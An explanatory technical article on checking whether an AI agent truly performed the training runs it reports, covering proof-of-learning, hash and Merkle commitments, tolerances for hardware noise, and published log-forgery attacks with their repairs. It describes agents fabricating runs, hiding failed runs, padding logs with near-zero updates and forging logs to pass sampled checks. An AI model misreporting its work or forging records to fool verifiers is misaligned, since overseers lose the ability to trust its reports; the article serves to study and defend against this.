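# Verifying that an AI agent really performed the computation it claims

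## What an agent claims when it reports an experiment

Verifying a computation means establishing that it happened as described. In machine learning, this is needed whenever one party trains or tests a model and another has to rely on the result. The party that claims to have done the work is the prover, and the party that checks the claim is the verifier. Many provers are now AI agents, which are language models that write code, run it, read the output and choose the next experiment without a person approving each step.

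Agents work too fast for people to practically watch them. Kahn (2026) reported in *‘The Karpathy Loop’* that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent tune the training of a small language model for two days, and it ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that sped up training. Agents often write the records of this work too. In the setup that *i tried letting agents do research* (2026) describes, they write each trial's result into a file called results.tsv.

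Suppose an agent reports 200 training runs of 10,000 steps each, with different settings from run to run. The best model came from run 137, according to the agent, and reached an accuracy of 91.2% on the test set, a collection of examples held back from training. This report can be false in at least five ways:

- Run 137 never took place. The agent made up the number, or a script printed it without training anything.
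- The run was shorter than reported, say 2,000 steps instead of 10,000.
- It used other data or other code. Test examples may have slipped into the training set, for instance.
- The 91.2% is a real number from the wrong place, such as run 173, or the accuracy on the training examples.
- The agent carried out 260 runs and left out the 60 that crashed or scored badly.

Some false reports involve no intention to deceive. An agent that confuses two log files will attach a real number to the wrong run, and the reader gets the same false result as if the agent had lied. Human authors pose similar problems. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (Keita and Homan, 2026) argues for signed records of every reported run and lists invented numbers, edited logs, selective reporting and fake training loops among the threats. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues,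 2026), a framework for checking training runs, adds tampering inside a run that otherwise looks normal.

Leaving out runs can change what a reported number means. Suppose an agent tried 200 equally good settings, each with a true accuracy of 88.4%, on a test set of 1,000 examples, and reported only the best score. Chance alone would spread the scores with a standard deviation of about one percentage point (the square root of 0.884 × 0.116 / 1,000). The best of 200 independent scores is on average about 2.75 standard deviations above the mean, or roughly 91.2% here. Scores on a shared test set are not fully independent, so the real effect would be smaller, but a reader who does not know how many runs there were cannot correct for it.

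### Claims about results and claims about work

"This model scores 91.2% on this test set" is an outcome claim. A verifier who has the test set and the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) can run the model on the set's 1,000 examples and count the correct answers. Run 137, which trained the model, took nearly 4,000 times as much computation as this test, if each of its 10,000 steps processed 128 examples and learning from an example takes about three times as much computation as answering it.

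Even this check, which takes little compute, may not give exactly the same result each time. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes language models whose answers vary even when the software always picks the most likely next word. The company traced most of the variation to changes in how many requests a server processes together. Its repaired software produced identical outputs in 1,000 repeats but reduced throughput by about 61.5%, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026). A verifier who counts 911 correct answers instead of 912 therefore has no reason to be suspicious.

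An agent makes a process claim when it says how it produced a result, such as "I trained this model for 10,000 steps on this data", "this number came from run 137" or "there were 200 runs". A correct score doesn't support any of these claims, because the agent could have downloaded the model, trained it for longer, or trained it on the test examples. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) treats verifying a model's properties and proving that training took place as separate research problems.

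Someone who only wants a working classifier often doesn't need to verify how it was trained, as long as they have fresh examples to test it on. Research findings do depend on how the training was done. "A learning rate of 0.01 works better than 0.1" compares two procedures, so it is unsupported if either run used settings other than the reported ones. The training process also matters for safety. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) point out in *OPEN-1B*, an account of a training run built for outside audit, that a few undisclosed training examples can be enough to plant a backdoor, meaning hidden behavior that a particular input triggers. An ordinary accuracy test would probably miss it.

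### Who writes the record

A training log is the natural evidence for a process claim, but its value depends on who could have written or changed it. Keita and Homan reviewed the measures that computer science conferences already use and found that none of them ties a reported number to an actual run. Authors fill in the checklists themselves. Code reviewers confirm that the code can run, but not that it produced the numbers in the paper. Popular logging platforms let authors choose what to record and which runs to share. To illustrate the problem, Keita and Homan present two plausible tables of results, both invented, and ask which one is real.

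In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 automated research systems. They found that 83% came with published code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution traces that a reader would need to reproduce a run.

If the agent can write to the folder that holds the logs, it can create a false log of run 137 as easily as any other text file. Faking the log is harder when a separate program records the run, especially if an outside party signs the record with a key that the agent never holds, because the agent can then no longer edit the log unnoticed. Keita and Homan concede that whoever controls the operating system can still feed the recorder false readings, and that a script can keep a processor busy while printing numbers its author chose.

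An agent's report is easier to check when the verifier or a neutral party owns the machine. If 200 runs of six minutes each require 20 hours of processor time and the cluster's usage records show only three, the report is false, however good the log looks. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026) similarly recommends that people check an agent's high-consequence actions against measurements outside the agent's control. Usage records can reveal missing work, but they cannot show that the processor time was spent on the claimed experiment.

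### What happens during a training run

To check the work itself, a verifier has to know what a step of training consists of. The usual method is stochastic gradient descent. The program takes a small group of training examples, called a batch, and measures the model's error on it. It then computes the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how fast the error would rise if that weight increased. Each weight moves a little in the opposite direction:

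W_new = W_old − learning rate × gradient

If a weight is 0.500, the learning rate is 0.1 and the gradient is 0.2, the new weight is 0.480. The program does this for every weight, then repeats the update on the next batch, starting from the new values. Run 137 consists of 10,000 such updates, and each depends on the one before.

A random number generator normally chooses the starting weights and the order of the batches. Someone else can reproduce these choices by starting the generator from the same number, called the seed, at least on similar equipment. Donaghy and colleagues note that the same seed produces three different sequences on an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA graphics processor (GPU) and an Apple GPU.

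Long runs save checkpoints, which contain the weights and usually the optimizer state. This state can include running averages of past gradients, which many training programs use to adjust the basic update. With a checkpoint every 100 steps, run 137 divides into 100 segments and the whole set of 200 runs into 20,000. A verifier who has the checkpoint at the start of a segment, the batches in order and the code can recompute those 100 steps and compare the result with the next checkpoint, without recomputing the other 9,900 steps in the run.

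### Why two honest runs end differently

The comparison is complicated because the same computation often gives different numbers. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits gets 1.00 if it adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004 from left to right, because each addition rounds back to 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and 1.00 + 0.008 rounds to 1.01. Real machines keep more digits but have the same problem. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6.

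Every gradient contains very long sums. A GPU splits them across thousands of parallel lanes, and some operations add the partial sums in whatever order the lanes finish. Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of this varying order in *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications*. When they shuffled a list of a million numbers, its sum changed by a few parts in a quadrillion. They then trained a small network 1,000 times with identical inputs, letting only one operation vary its order of addition. No two runs produced the same weights, though all reached a similar error.

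Matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the computation, usually gives exactly the same result each time on one device. But *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) explains that different GPU designs may use different multiplication routines, which add numbers in different orders. A verifier using a different GPU model should therefore expect the final digits to differ even if the prover is honest.

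These differences can grow over a whole run. To isolate the effect, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) removed all other randomness in *The Butterfly Effect*, copied a network partway through training and slightly disturbed one copy. Early in training, changing a single weight was enough to make the copies end up as distinctly different networks. The same change had much less effect later in training. A short segment gives rounding differences less time to build up than a full run, so it is a better unit to check.

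An honest repeat of run 137 will probably come close to 91.2% but end with different weights. *Error Diffusion Replaces Latent Weights* (2026) reports that repeats of one configuration with the same seed still differed by up to about 0.02 nats, a unit for measuring a language model's prediction error. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) reports that models trained on different GPU types can match in accuracy and still make very different predictions on individual examples. Because honest repeats can differ, a verifier has to set a tolerance, the largest difference it will accept, and a dishonest prover may be able to keep a false result within it.

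Some developers force a fixed order of addition. DeepSeek, for example, made the training software for its V4 model deterministic from end to end, according to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026). Deterministic mode can reduce throughput by up to 37.9%, according to *DASH* (2026), and a result that repeats exactly on one machine can still differ on another.

### Running everything again

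The most direct check is full re-execution, in which the verifier repeats all 200 runs. This is reasonable for small experiments. Karpathy's 700 runs could be repeated in about two more days on the same hardware.

Full re-execution takes too much computation to be a general answer. The example contains two million training steps, so a verifier would have to run two million more and would save little by delegating the work to an agent. For larger models, most outsiders lack the computing resources to repeat the training. Donaghy and colleagues trained their language model of 1.6 billion weights for 29.5 days on 48 GPUs, or almost four GPU-years. They consider it infeasible to replay the whole run on a single machine and ask many auditors to check individual steps instead. To make those steps repeat exactly on different hardware, they accepted training about five times slower than with optimized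 standard software.

Without such preparation, the verifier uses as much compute as the original training run and ends up with different weights. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that training from a new random start has no single correct result to compare against. Full re-execution also cannot reveal undisclosed runs, such as 60 experiments that an agent ran but left out of a report of 200.

### Commitments and sampled checks

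A verifier can use less computation by recomputing only a random sample of segments, which is the idea behind proof-of-learning, a scheme from 2021. This works only if the agent cannot change the record after learning which segments the verifier will check. Otherwise, the agent could compute only those segments and invent the rest.

An agent can commit to its training log by publishing the log's hash. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string; SHA-256, a common choice, produces 64 characters. Changing one digit of the file gives an entirely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same string. The agent can therefore keep the log private for now, but any later change to it will be detectable. The hash doesn't show that the log is true, since an agent can commit to an invented log in the same way.

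A Merkle tree lets the verifier confirm one checkpoint without obtaining all the others, which a single hash of the whole log would require. The agent hashes each checkpoint separately, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash, the root, remains. It publishes the root as its commitment. Run 137 has 101 checkpoints, including the starting point. To prove that one of them belongs to the record, the agent hands over that checkpoint and at most seven hashes. The verifier uses them to recompute the root and compares the result with the published one. For a single tree covering all 200 runs, 15 hashes would be enough.

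The segments must be chosen after the prover commits. Nguyen and colleagues derive the choice from a number that does not yet exist at that point, such as the hash of the next block on a public ledger.

Any such check can be judged by its completeness and soundness, which Nguyen and colleagues write as two bounds. Completeness means that an honest record passes with probability at least 1 − α, where α is the rate of wrongful rejection. Soundness means that a false record passes with at most a small, stated probability β, whatever the prover tries. For a given method, a tighter tolerance catches more forgeries but also rejects more honest runs that added the same numbers in a different order.

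If a fraction s of the segments is fake and the verifier recomputes k segments chosen at random, the probability that it misses every fake is at most (1 − s)^k. Suppose the agent invented 10 of the 100 segments of run 137. Then 20 checks miss the fraud at most about 12% of the time, and 44 checks bring that below 1%. If the agent faked only one segment, 44 checks would miss it more than half the time. The formula also assumes that every fake segment fails when recomputed, which is false if the prover can construct false checkpoints that stay within the tolerance.

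## 2021: the first proof-of-learning scheme

In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), Jia, Yaghini and colleagues proposed checking a training run by recomputing only parts of it. The prover saves checkpoints during training, along with the details needed to repeat the steps between them. The verifier repeats a few segments from each epoch (one full pass through the training data) and accepts the run if each result is close enough to the corresponding saved checkpoint. The prover trains the model as usual and only has to keep a more detailed record.

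### Proof-of-work and the two intended uses

The idea draws on proof-of-work, in which a prover shows that they spent computing time on a task. In *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, Dwork and Naor (1992) suggested that email programs should require each message to include the answer to a moderately hard calculation. One example is finding a square root modulo a prime, a number whose square leaves a given remainder when divided by the prime. For a 1,024-bit prime, every known method takes the sender at least about 1,000 multiplications, while the recipient needs only one to check the answer. This work hardly matters to someone sending a single message, but it adds up for someone sending a million.

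Jakobsson and Juels (1999), in *Proofs of Work and Bread Pudding Protocols*, defined the technique more carefully and measured its efficiency as the ratio of the prover's work to the verifier's. In the square root example, the ratio is about 1,000. In training, by contrast, recomputing a step takes as much work as computing it the first time, so a proof-of-learning saves the verifier work only by leaving most steps unchecked. Jakobsson and Juels mention an earlier proposal of this kind, in which Monrose and colleagues split a computation into pieces and checked a random subset. Training does produce something useful, whereas Dwork and Naor noted that their calculations served only to deter senders.

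Jia and colleagues designed their scheme partly for disputes over who owns a model. The party that trained the model can show its intermediate weights to a court, while a thief who has only the final weights cannot. They also designed it for owners who divide training among many outside workers. Each worker is then a prover, and the owner checks that none returned wrong results because of a hardware fault or sabotage.

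An agent that reports 200 training runs is much like one of these workers. If it downloads a finished model and claims to have trained it, it is more like the thief, because it has the final weights and must invent a training history that leads to them.

Jia and colleagues assume that a cheater knows the final weights, the network's architecture and the training settings, and can read and even alter the training data. The cheater does not know the random choices that shaped the original run. The scheme should then satisfy two conditions on average:

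cost of verifying ≤ cost of training ≤ cost of forging

Jia and colleagues do not count a forgery as a successful attack if it takes as much computation as honest training, because the forger saves no work.

### What the prover records

The training log has four parts:

- the weights at every k-th step, where k is the checkpoint interval
- the list of training examples in each batch, in order
- hashes of those examples
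- the settings, such as the learning rate and the type of optimizer

The code that Jia and colleagues released with the paper saves a checkpoint, including the optimizer state, every 100 steps by default. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) later clarified in *Are adversarial examples against proof-of-learning adversarial?* that the verifier is supposed to choose this interval, k.

After training, the prover encrypts the log with the verifier's public key, so that only the verifier can read it, and signs it. The prover then publishes the encrypted log, or only its signature, with a timestamp. A thief who copies the file later cannot claim to have published it first. The timestamp, like a hash, does not show that the training took place.

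If the training data are private, the prover can hold them back until someone asks for a check. The published hashes then prevent the prover from making up a new dataset to fit the checkpoints. The verifier may still see most of the data in the end. Suppose a run lasts E epochs of S steps, and the verifier recomputes Q segments of k steps in each epoch. The expected share of the dataset that the verifier needs is

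1 − (1 − Qk/S)^E

With 200 epochs of 390 steps and one segment per epoch, this comes to about 40% for one-step segments and more than 99% for ten-step segments. Jia and colleagues suggest that cryptographic methods could let the verifier do the check without seeing the data, though this would take more computation.

### Checking where the run started

Recomputing segments shows how the weights changed, but a prover can also lie about the starting weights. For example, a thief could train a stolen model for a few more steps and present those steps as the whole run, claiming that the stolen weights were a lucky random start.

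The verifier therefore tests whether the first checkpoint looks random. Training programs usually draw each layer's starting weights from a known distribution, such as a bell curve centered on zero. The prover must name a distribution from a public list, and the verifier compares each layer's weights with it using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For every possible value, the test compares the share of weights below it with the share expected from the distribution, and records the largest gap. The p-value is the probability that weights drawn from that distribution would produce a gap at least that large. The verifier rejects the log if any layer's p-value is below a chosen level (0.01 in the experiments).

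The test was very sensitive to training. ResNet-20, an image classifier with 20 layers, failed it after seven training steps on average, and the deeper ResNet-50 failed it after one. By then ResNet-20 was 10.5% accurate on a task with ten classes and ResNet-50 was 1.1% accurate on a task with 100 classes, both barely better than guessing.

Honest starting weights can also fail the test. If the verifier tests 20 layers separately at the 0.01 level, about 18% of honest runs will have at least one failing layer (1 − 0.99^20). A stricter level for each layer would solve this, but Jia and colleagues recommend such a correction only when the layers' starting weights depend on one another.

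Many developers fine-tune an existing model, which means they start training from its weights instead of random ones. The prover must then also supply a valid log for the existing model and for each model before it, back to one that started from random weights. Jia and colleagues call this a chain of trust. The verifier keeps a record of logs that have passed, so a popular starting model needs to be checked only once.

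Longer chains are more likely to fail because every log in them has to pass. If ten honest logs each have a 95% chance of passing, the whole chain has only a 60% chance. An agent that fine-tunes a downloaded model cannot complete the chain unless the model's developer kept such a log.

### Recomputing the largest updates

Once the starting weights have passed, the verifier goes through the log one epoch at a time:

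1. Measure how far the weights moved between each checkpoint and the next.
2. Choose the Q segments with the largest movements.
3. For each of these, check the training examples against their hashes, load the checkpoint at the start of the segment and train for k steps with the recorded batches and settings.
4. Measure the distance between the recomputed weights and the next checkpoint. Reject the whole log if the distance exceeds the tolerance, δ.

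Jia and colleagues chose the largest movements because honest training tends to proceed in small steps, and a big jump may be where a cheater joined two unrelated pieces of training. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) wrote in a blog post, *Arbitrating the integrity of stochastic gradient descent with proof-of-learning*, that checking one or two segments per epoch was enough to catch the forgeries they had considered.

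The drawback is that a prover who knows Q can predict the choice while writing the log, because the log's contents determine it. A random draw after the commitment would prevent this.

### Why the segments have to be short

The verifier starts each segment from a saved checkpoint because small rounding differences build up over a run. Jia and colleagues represent these differences by adding a noise term to the usual training step:

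W_(t+1) = W_t − η × gradient + z_t

Here W_t stands for the weights at step t, η is the learning rate and z_t is the small random error that hardware and software add at that step. Jia and colleagues assume that the errors at different steps are independent and follow the same distribution.

Under this assumption, each step adds the same amount of entropy, a measure of how much information it takes to describe an uncertain outcome. The entropy of a whole run therefore grows in proportion to the number of steps. This result, the paper's entropy-growth theorem, implies that the number of possible training histories grows exponentially. If the noise at each step had just two equally likely values, for example, there would be 2^100 possible histories after 100 steps. A verifier who starts from a saved checkpoint has to deal only with the noise from the next k steps.

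The theorem counts possible histories but does not show how much their final weights differ. Many slightly different histories could, in principle, lead to nearly the same weights. The theorem also depends on noise. On a system that repeats every calculation exactly, z_t is zero and the verifier can reproduce the whole run. The practical case for short segments therefore comes from measurements.

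Jia and colleagues trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes, and ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, which has the same number of images in 100 classes. Each run lasted 200 epochs of 390 steps, with 128 images per batch. They then repeated the training with the same starting weights and batches. According to Fang and colleagues, the original and the repeat ran on different machines.

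They measured the l2 distance between the results (the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding weights). To put this on a common scale, they divided it by the distance between two models they had trained independently, with different starting weights and batch orders. A value near 1 means the repeat was about as far from the original as an unrelated model would be. The CIFAR-100 figures come from the same paper.

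| Normalized l2 error | ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the full run | 0.955 | 0.815 |
| Repeating the full run with deterministic operations | 0.569 | 0.816 |
| Repeating one step at a time | 0.001 | 0.002 |

On CIFAR-10, repeating the full training run produced a model almost as far from the original as an unrelated one, but repeating each step from its saved checkpoint gave nearly identical weights. Turning on deterministic operations, which replace some calculations whose results vary between runs, reduced the error for ResNet-20 but left it far too large for a useful check. This software setting also slowed training considerably and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. It did not help ResNet-50, probably because most of that model's noise came from operations the setting does not cover.

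Segments can be longer than one step. On CIFAR-10, repeating a segment as long as a whole epoch still gave a smaller error than repeating the full training run with deterministic operations. The learning rate had little effect on the error until Jia and colleagues set it to 1. The error then rose sharply, perhaps because training became unstable. A verifier may therefore reject unstable runs from an agent that is honestly testing a wide range of learning rates.

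### Setting the tolerance

The tolerance has to be larger than the error of an honest repeat and much smaller than the distance between unrelated models. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, unrelated models are about 71 apart in l2 distance. That leaves a wide range, and Jia and colleagues gave differing advice on where in it to set the tolerance:

- Their blog post puts it two orders of magnitude below the distance between unrelated models, which would be about 0.7 here.
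- Their code uses 10 by default, with segments of 100 steps.
- The paper suggests the average size of a few training updates as a rule of thumb.

The last of these is risky because, if each segment is one step long and the tolerance is as large as an ordinary update, the verifier may accept a step in which the weights did not change.

A tight tolerance can also cause honest logs to be rejected, because a log must pass every check. If an honest log has a 99.9% chance of passing each of 200 checks, it passes all of them only 82% of the time.

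The verifier applies the same tolerance throughout the run, which would be reasonable if the noise had the same distribution at every step, as the entropy theorem assumes. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), a group that includes the whole original team, call that assumption oversimplified in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*. If the noise varies, a tolerance wide enough for the noisiest honest segment is wider than less noisy segments need, and a cheater can exploit the excess.

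### What storage and checking cost

The prover stores about E·S/k checkpoints, and the verifier recomputes about E·Q·k steps. In the experiments E was 200 and S was 390, so each run had 78,000 steps. Fang and colleagues put ResNet-20 at 270,000 weights, so a checkpoint takes about 1.1 megabytes at four bytes per weight. The table shows the resulting storage and recomputation if the verifier checks one segment per epoch (Q = 1).

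| Steps between checkpoints (k) | Checkpoints | Storage | Steps to recompute | Share of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78,000 | 84 GB | 200 | 0.26% |
| 10 | 7,800 | 8.4 GB | 2,000 | 2.6% |
| 100 | 780 | 0.84 GB | 20,000 | 26% |
| 390 | 200 | 0.22 GB | 78,000 | 100% |

Longer intervals between checkpoints save storage but make the verifier recompute more. Jia and colleagues point out that developers commonly save one checkpoint per epoch anyway, so using that interval needs no extra storage. But each epoch is then a single segment, and the verifier has to repeat the entire run. The released code checks two segments per epoch by default, so with its interval of 100 steps the verifier recomputes about half of the run.

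Run 137 has 10,000 steps, divided into 100 segments. If the training set has 50,000 examples and each batch has 128, the run lasts about 26 epochs, so a verifier who checks one segment per epoch would recompute about 26 of the 100 segments. Across all 200 runs, the verifier would recompute about 520,000 of the two million steps.

These storage figures cover only the weights. The optimizer in the released code keeps one more number per weight, which roughly doubles the storage. For a larger model, such as a language model with 1.6 billion weights, 780 checkpoints would take about 5 terabytes without the optimizer state. Jia and colleagues halve the space for the weights by storing each one in two bytes instead of four, which they found adds very little error.

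They decided against using a Merkle tree to reduce storage further because recomputed weights differ slightly from the originals and therefore have a different hash. However, the verifier can use the hash to confirm that the prover has handed over the original checkpoint, then measure how far the recomputed weights are from it, without hashing them. Nguyen and colleagues use a Merkle tree for each epoch, and their prover keeps only the segments that the verifier later draws for checking. This would not work with the 2021 selection rule, because the verifier needs every checkpoint to find the largest movements. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) relies mainly on quick fingerprints of the model's behavior and only occasionally replays parts of the training.

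### How hard it is to forge a log

Jia and colleagues analyzed two ways a cheater could fake a training history for stolen final weights. The cheater can work backward from those weights to a plausible starting point, or train forward from a random one and try to reach the stolen weights with little computation.

Working backward means solving an equation for every step. Suppose a final weight is 0.480 and the learning rate is 0.1. The cheater needs an earlier weight w for which

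w − 0.1 × gradient(w) = 0.480

The gradient depends on w, which the cheater does not know, so the cheater has to guess w, compute the gradient there, see how far off the result is and adjust the guess. Each guess takes at least as much computation as one training step. In tests on a small network, this method needed at least ten times as many gradient calculations as training did. Jia and colleagues also proved, under their noise model, that the backward process has at least as much entropy as the forward one, so a cheater has practically no chance of recovering the exact original history.

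The backward histories were also less accurate than honest ones. After 50 backward steps, the normalized l2 error was 0.048 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.001 for honest training. An error of 0.048 corresponds to a distance of about 3.4, which is above a tolerance of 0.7 but below the released code's default of 10. A verifier with a loose tolerance would therefore have to rely on the starting-weights test. The backward histories clearly failed that test, with a smallest p-value of around 10^−28 on CIFAR-10.

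For the forward approach, Jia and colleagues tried joining two genuine pieces of training. The cheater briefly trains a new network from a random start, jumps to the stolen weights and then fine-tunes them for one epoch. Only the jump is fake, so a verifier that checks 200 of the 78,000 steps at random has only about a 1 in 390 chance of finding it. Checking the largest step in each epoch takes the same work and finds the jump, because the jump is about as long as the distance between two unrelated models.

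Jia and colleagues acknowledge that a cheater who knows Q can defeat this check. The cheater can use a very high learning rate to add Q genuine steps that are even larger than the jump, and the verifier will recompute those instead. The researchers suggest checking more segments, adding some random checks, or testing the model's accuracy during the run, which such large steps would probably reduce.

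The cheater could also try to avoid a jump by adding to the training objective a penalty that pulls the weights toward the stolen ones. The verifier would reject this because the penalty contains the final weights, which an honest prover would not have at the start. It is also difficult to hide the pull in altered training examples, because the penalty does not depend on the examples and its gradient cannot be used to work out how to alter them. Jia and colleagues tried search methods that do not use gradients, but these needed far more computation than training.

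Jia and colleagues give no general proof of their abstract's claim that forging a log takes at least as much work as gradient descent. They conjecture that this holds for forgers who work backward with numerical equation solvers, and say they know of no way to prove it formally. For forgers who train forward, they show that particular attacks fail against particular checks. They also give no bound β on the chance of a false log passing that would hold whatever the prover tries.

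Fang and colleagues explain that a general proof is difficult because it depends on unsolved problems in learning theory. It would have to show that someone who knows the final weights cannot find any valid path to them with less computation than training requires. By 2022, researchers had published forgeries that took less computation than honest training.

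## 2021 to 2025: forged training logs and the repairs they prompted

A forged log, also called a spoof, is a training log that passes the verifier's check although nobody did the training it describes. In 2021, the same year as the original proof-of-learning scheme, Zhang, Liu and colleagues presented forged logs that took less computation than honest training in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*.

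Zhang and colleagues exploited that scheme's threat model, which allows the cheater to alter the training data. An adversarial example is an image altered too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make a model misclassify it. They used similar alterations to influence how training on an image changes the model's weights.

They tested the same networks as Jia and colleagues on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and a third network on ten classes of ImageNet photographs. Two of their three methods produced logs that passed. On CIFAR-10, the faster of the two gave smaller errors than an honest log on all four distance measures when the forged log had more than 1,000 steps, and it took less time than honest training when the log had fewer than 6,000. The honest run had 78,000 steps. On CIFAR-100, the workable range was narrower, from 1,500 to 4,000 steps.

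Several follow-up checks would not have exposed these forged logs. The intermediate models' accuracy rose much as it does in honest training, and the altered images looked unchanged. The forgery methods also worked when the forger and the honest trainer used separate halves of the dataset, so a verifier could not find the forgery by comparing the two sets of images.

### The dispute over the first forgeries

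Fang and colleagues agreed that the scheme was insecure but disputed the evidence. They could not get the first of the three methods to converge, and wrote that its inventors had never evaluated it. Zhang and colleagues do report a test on CIFAR-10, but the method did badly, with a normalized l2 error of 0.28, compared with 0.03 for an honest log that took about the same time to produce. Neither team's results suggest that this method threatens a verifier.

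Fang and colleagues offer an intuitive explanation for the failure. A CIFAR-10 image is 3,072 whole numbers between 0 and 255, while one update to ResNet-20 changes 270,000 weights by arbitrary amounts, so altering an image can produce only a tiny share of the possible updates. The argument is weaker for a full batch of 128 images, which has about 393,000 adjustable values.

Fang and colleagues reproduced the second attack, but only with a lenient verifier. For CIFAR-100, Zhang and colleagues used segments of 100 steps and a tolerance of 0.1, or one tenth of the distance between two unrelated models. When Fang and colleagues cut both values tenfold, the method no longer converged. They argue that the verifier should choose these values, so an attack that depends on the prover choosing them proves little.

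The objection is fair, but a verifier using the defaults in Jia and colleagues' code would have been no stricter, because the default tolerance of 10 is about 14% of the distance between unrelated ResNet-20 models.

Fang and colleagues then asked what a verifier has to assume for the check to work at all. They identified three assumptions:

- Reproducibility: anyone can repeat an honest training step with an error below a known limit.
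- Representativeness: a verifier can judge the whole log from a small part of it.
- Cheapness: knowing a model's final weights does not make it cheaper to produce a valid log for them.

### A fixed tolerance accepts logs without training

With Jia and colleagues' fixed tolerance, the verifier checks only whether the recorded and recomputed weights end up close together, not whether either set moved by a plausible amount.

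Suppose the verifier allows recomputed and recorded weights to be up to 0.7 apart. Two neighboring checkpoints in the log are 0.01 apart, and recomputing the segment between them also moves the weights by 0.01, but in an unrelated direction. The recomputed and recorded weights are then at most 0.02 apart, so the verifier accepts the segment even though the recorded movement has nothing to do with the training data.

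Fang and colleagues tested this weakness against the most thorough verifier, which recomputes every update. They set the normalized tolerance to 0.008, or about 0.57 in l2 distance for ResNet-20. Logs forged without any training passed on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with errors far below the tolerance at every step. Producing them was more than 40 times faster than with the earlier method and did not depend on segment length.

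Checking more segments would not have helped, because the verifier had already checked them all. Lowering the fixed tolerance does not solve the problem either, because the noisiest honest steps start to fail and a forger can make the recorded movements even smaller.

*Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) points out two obstacles for the forger: the verifier may keep the tolerance secret, and an extremely small learning rate in the log looks suspicious. The second is of limited use in an audit of AI agents, because they may have good reasons to try very small learning rates, and a verifier who rejected all such runs would reject honest experiments too.

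The weakness also matters when nobody has stolen a model. If an agent stopped run 137 after 2,000 steps and reported 10,000, it could fill in the missing 8,000 with log entries in which the weights barely change. Real training often looks similar near the end, so the verifier needs a way to distinguish forged steps from real ones.

### A tolerance scaled to the size of the step

The repair that Fang and colleagues propose is to make the tolerance depend on how far the weights moved. If g is the recorded movement over a segment and g′ is the movement the verifier gets by recomputing it, the verifier accepts the segment only if

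‖g − g′‖ < c × the smaller of ‖g‖ and ‖g′‖

Here ‖g‖ is the length of the movement and c is a constant the verifier chooses. In the example above, both movements have length 0.01, so with c = 1 the tolerance falls from 0.7 to 0.01.

This rule limits how much the two movements can differ in direction as well as in length. With c = 1, they must point within 60 degrees of each other, and neither can be twice as long as the other. With c = 0.5, they must point within about 29 degrees of each other. Two unrelated directions in a space of 270,000 weights are almost always close to 90 degrees apart. At 90 degrees, the ends of the two movements are farther apart than either movement is long, so the segment fails however small the movements are.

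Fang and colleagues tested the rule with c = 1, and it rejected both their own forged logs and those made with the earlier method. To check whether it would also reject honest training with small updates, they trained a model at one hundredth of the usual learning rate, and all five runs passed. They write that the rule stops all current and past attacks, but the test they report covers only these two kinds of forged log.

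Zhang and colleagues had suggested a simpler rule, with a looser tolerance early in training and a tighter one later, because honest errors shrink as the model settles. They also noted that a forger could adapt to such a schedule. Adapting to the scaled rule is harder because its tolerance shrinks with the recorded movements.

This verification rule may still not be the best possible. Fang and colleagues proved that each step has a smallest tolerance that still accepts a required share of honest repeats. For any forging method, a largest tolerance keeps the share of accepted forgeries below a chosen limit. If the first tolerance is larger than the second, no tolerance meets both targets.

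The proofs show that these values exist but not how to calculate them. To calculate them, the verifier would need to know how the noise is distributed at each step, which depends on the hardware, the software and the weights. In practice, the verifier may also reject honest runs, because when an update is so small that much of it is rounding error, two honest repeats may point in quite different directions.

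### Predictable checks miss the invalid updates

A verifier who recomputes only part of a log relies on that part being representative. Under Fang and colleagues' strict definition, a group of updates is representative if it contains an invalid update whenever the log does. Checking such a group would be as good as checking the whole log.

Jia and colleagues designed a verifier that recomputes the largest updates in each epoch. They acknowledged that a prover who knows the number of checks could add genuine updates larger than the forged ones. Fang and colleagues later carried out this attack against a verifier that made five checks per epoch. Each epoch of the forged log contained five large, genuine updates, so the verifier checked only those and found nothing wrong. If each segment is one step long, five genuine updates out of 390 per epoch are 1.3% of the training.

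The rule fails because the size of one update is weak evidence of whether the others are valid. A better rule would have to account for how updates depend on one another, for example whether a later update could have occurred if an earlier one were false. Finding a small group of updates with this property is an open problem.

Choosing segments at random after the prover has committed to the log avoids the need for such a group. If 385 of the 390 updates in an epoch are invalid, the chance that five random checks all land on the valid ones is less than one in a billion. But random selection also needs a tolerance that makes each invalid update fail when the verifier recomputes it.

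Five random checks of a training log with 390 updates would find a single invalid update only 1.3% of the time. If that update is a large jump, checking the largest updates may find it immediately, so a verifier has reason to combine the two methods.

### Does knowing the final weights make a log cheaper?

The third assumption concerns forged logs in which every update is genuine. A verifier would accept such a log even after recomputing all of it without error. The only protection against this is Jia and colleagues' condition that forging a log must take at least as much computation, on average, as honest training.

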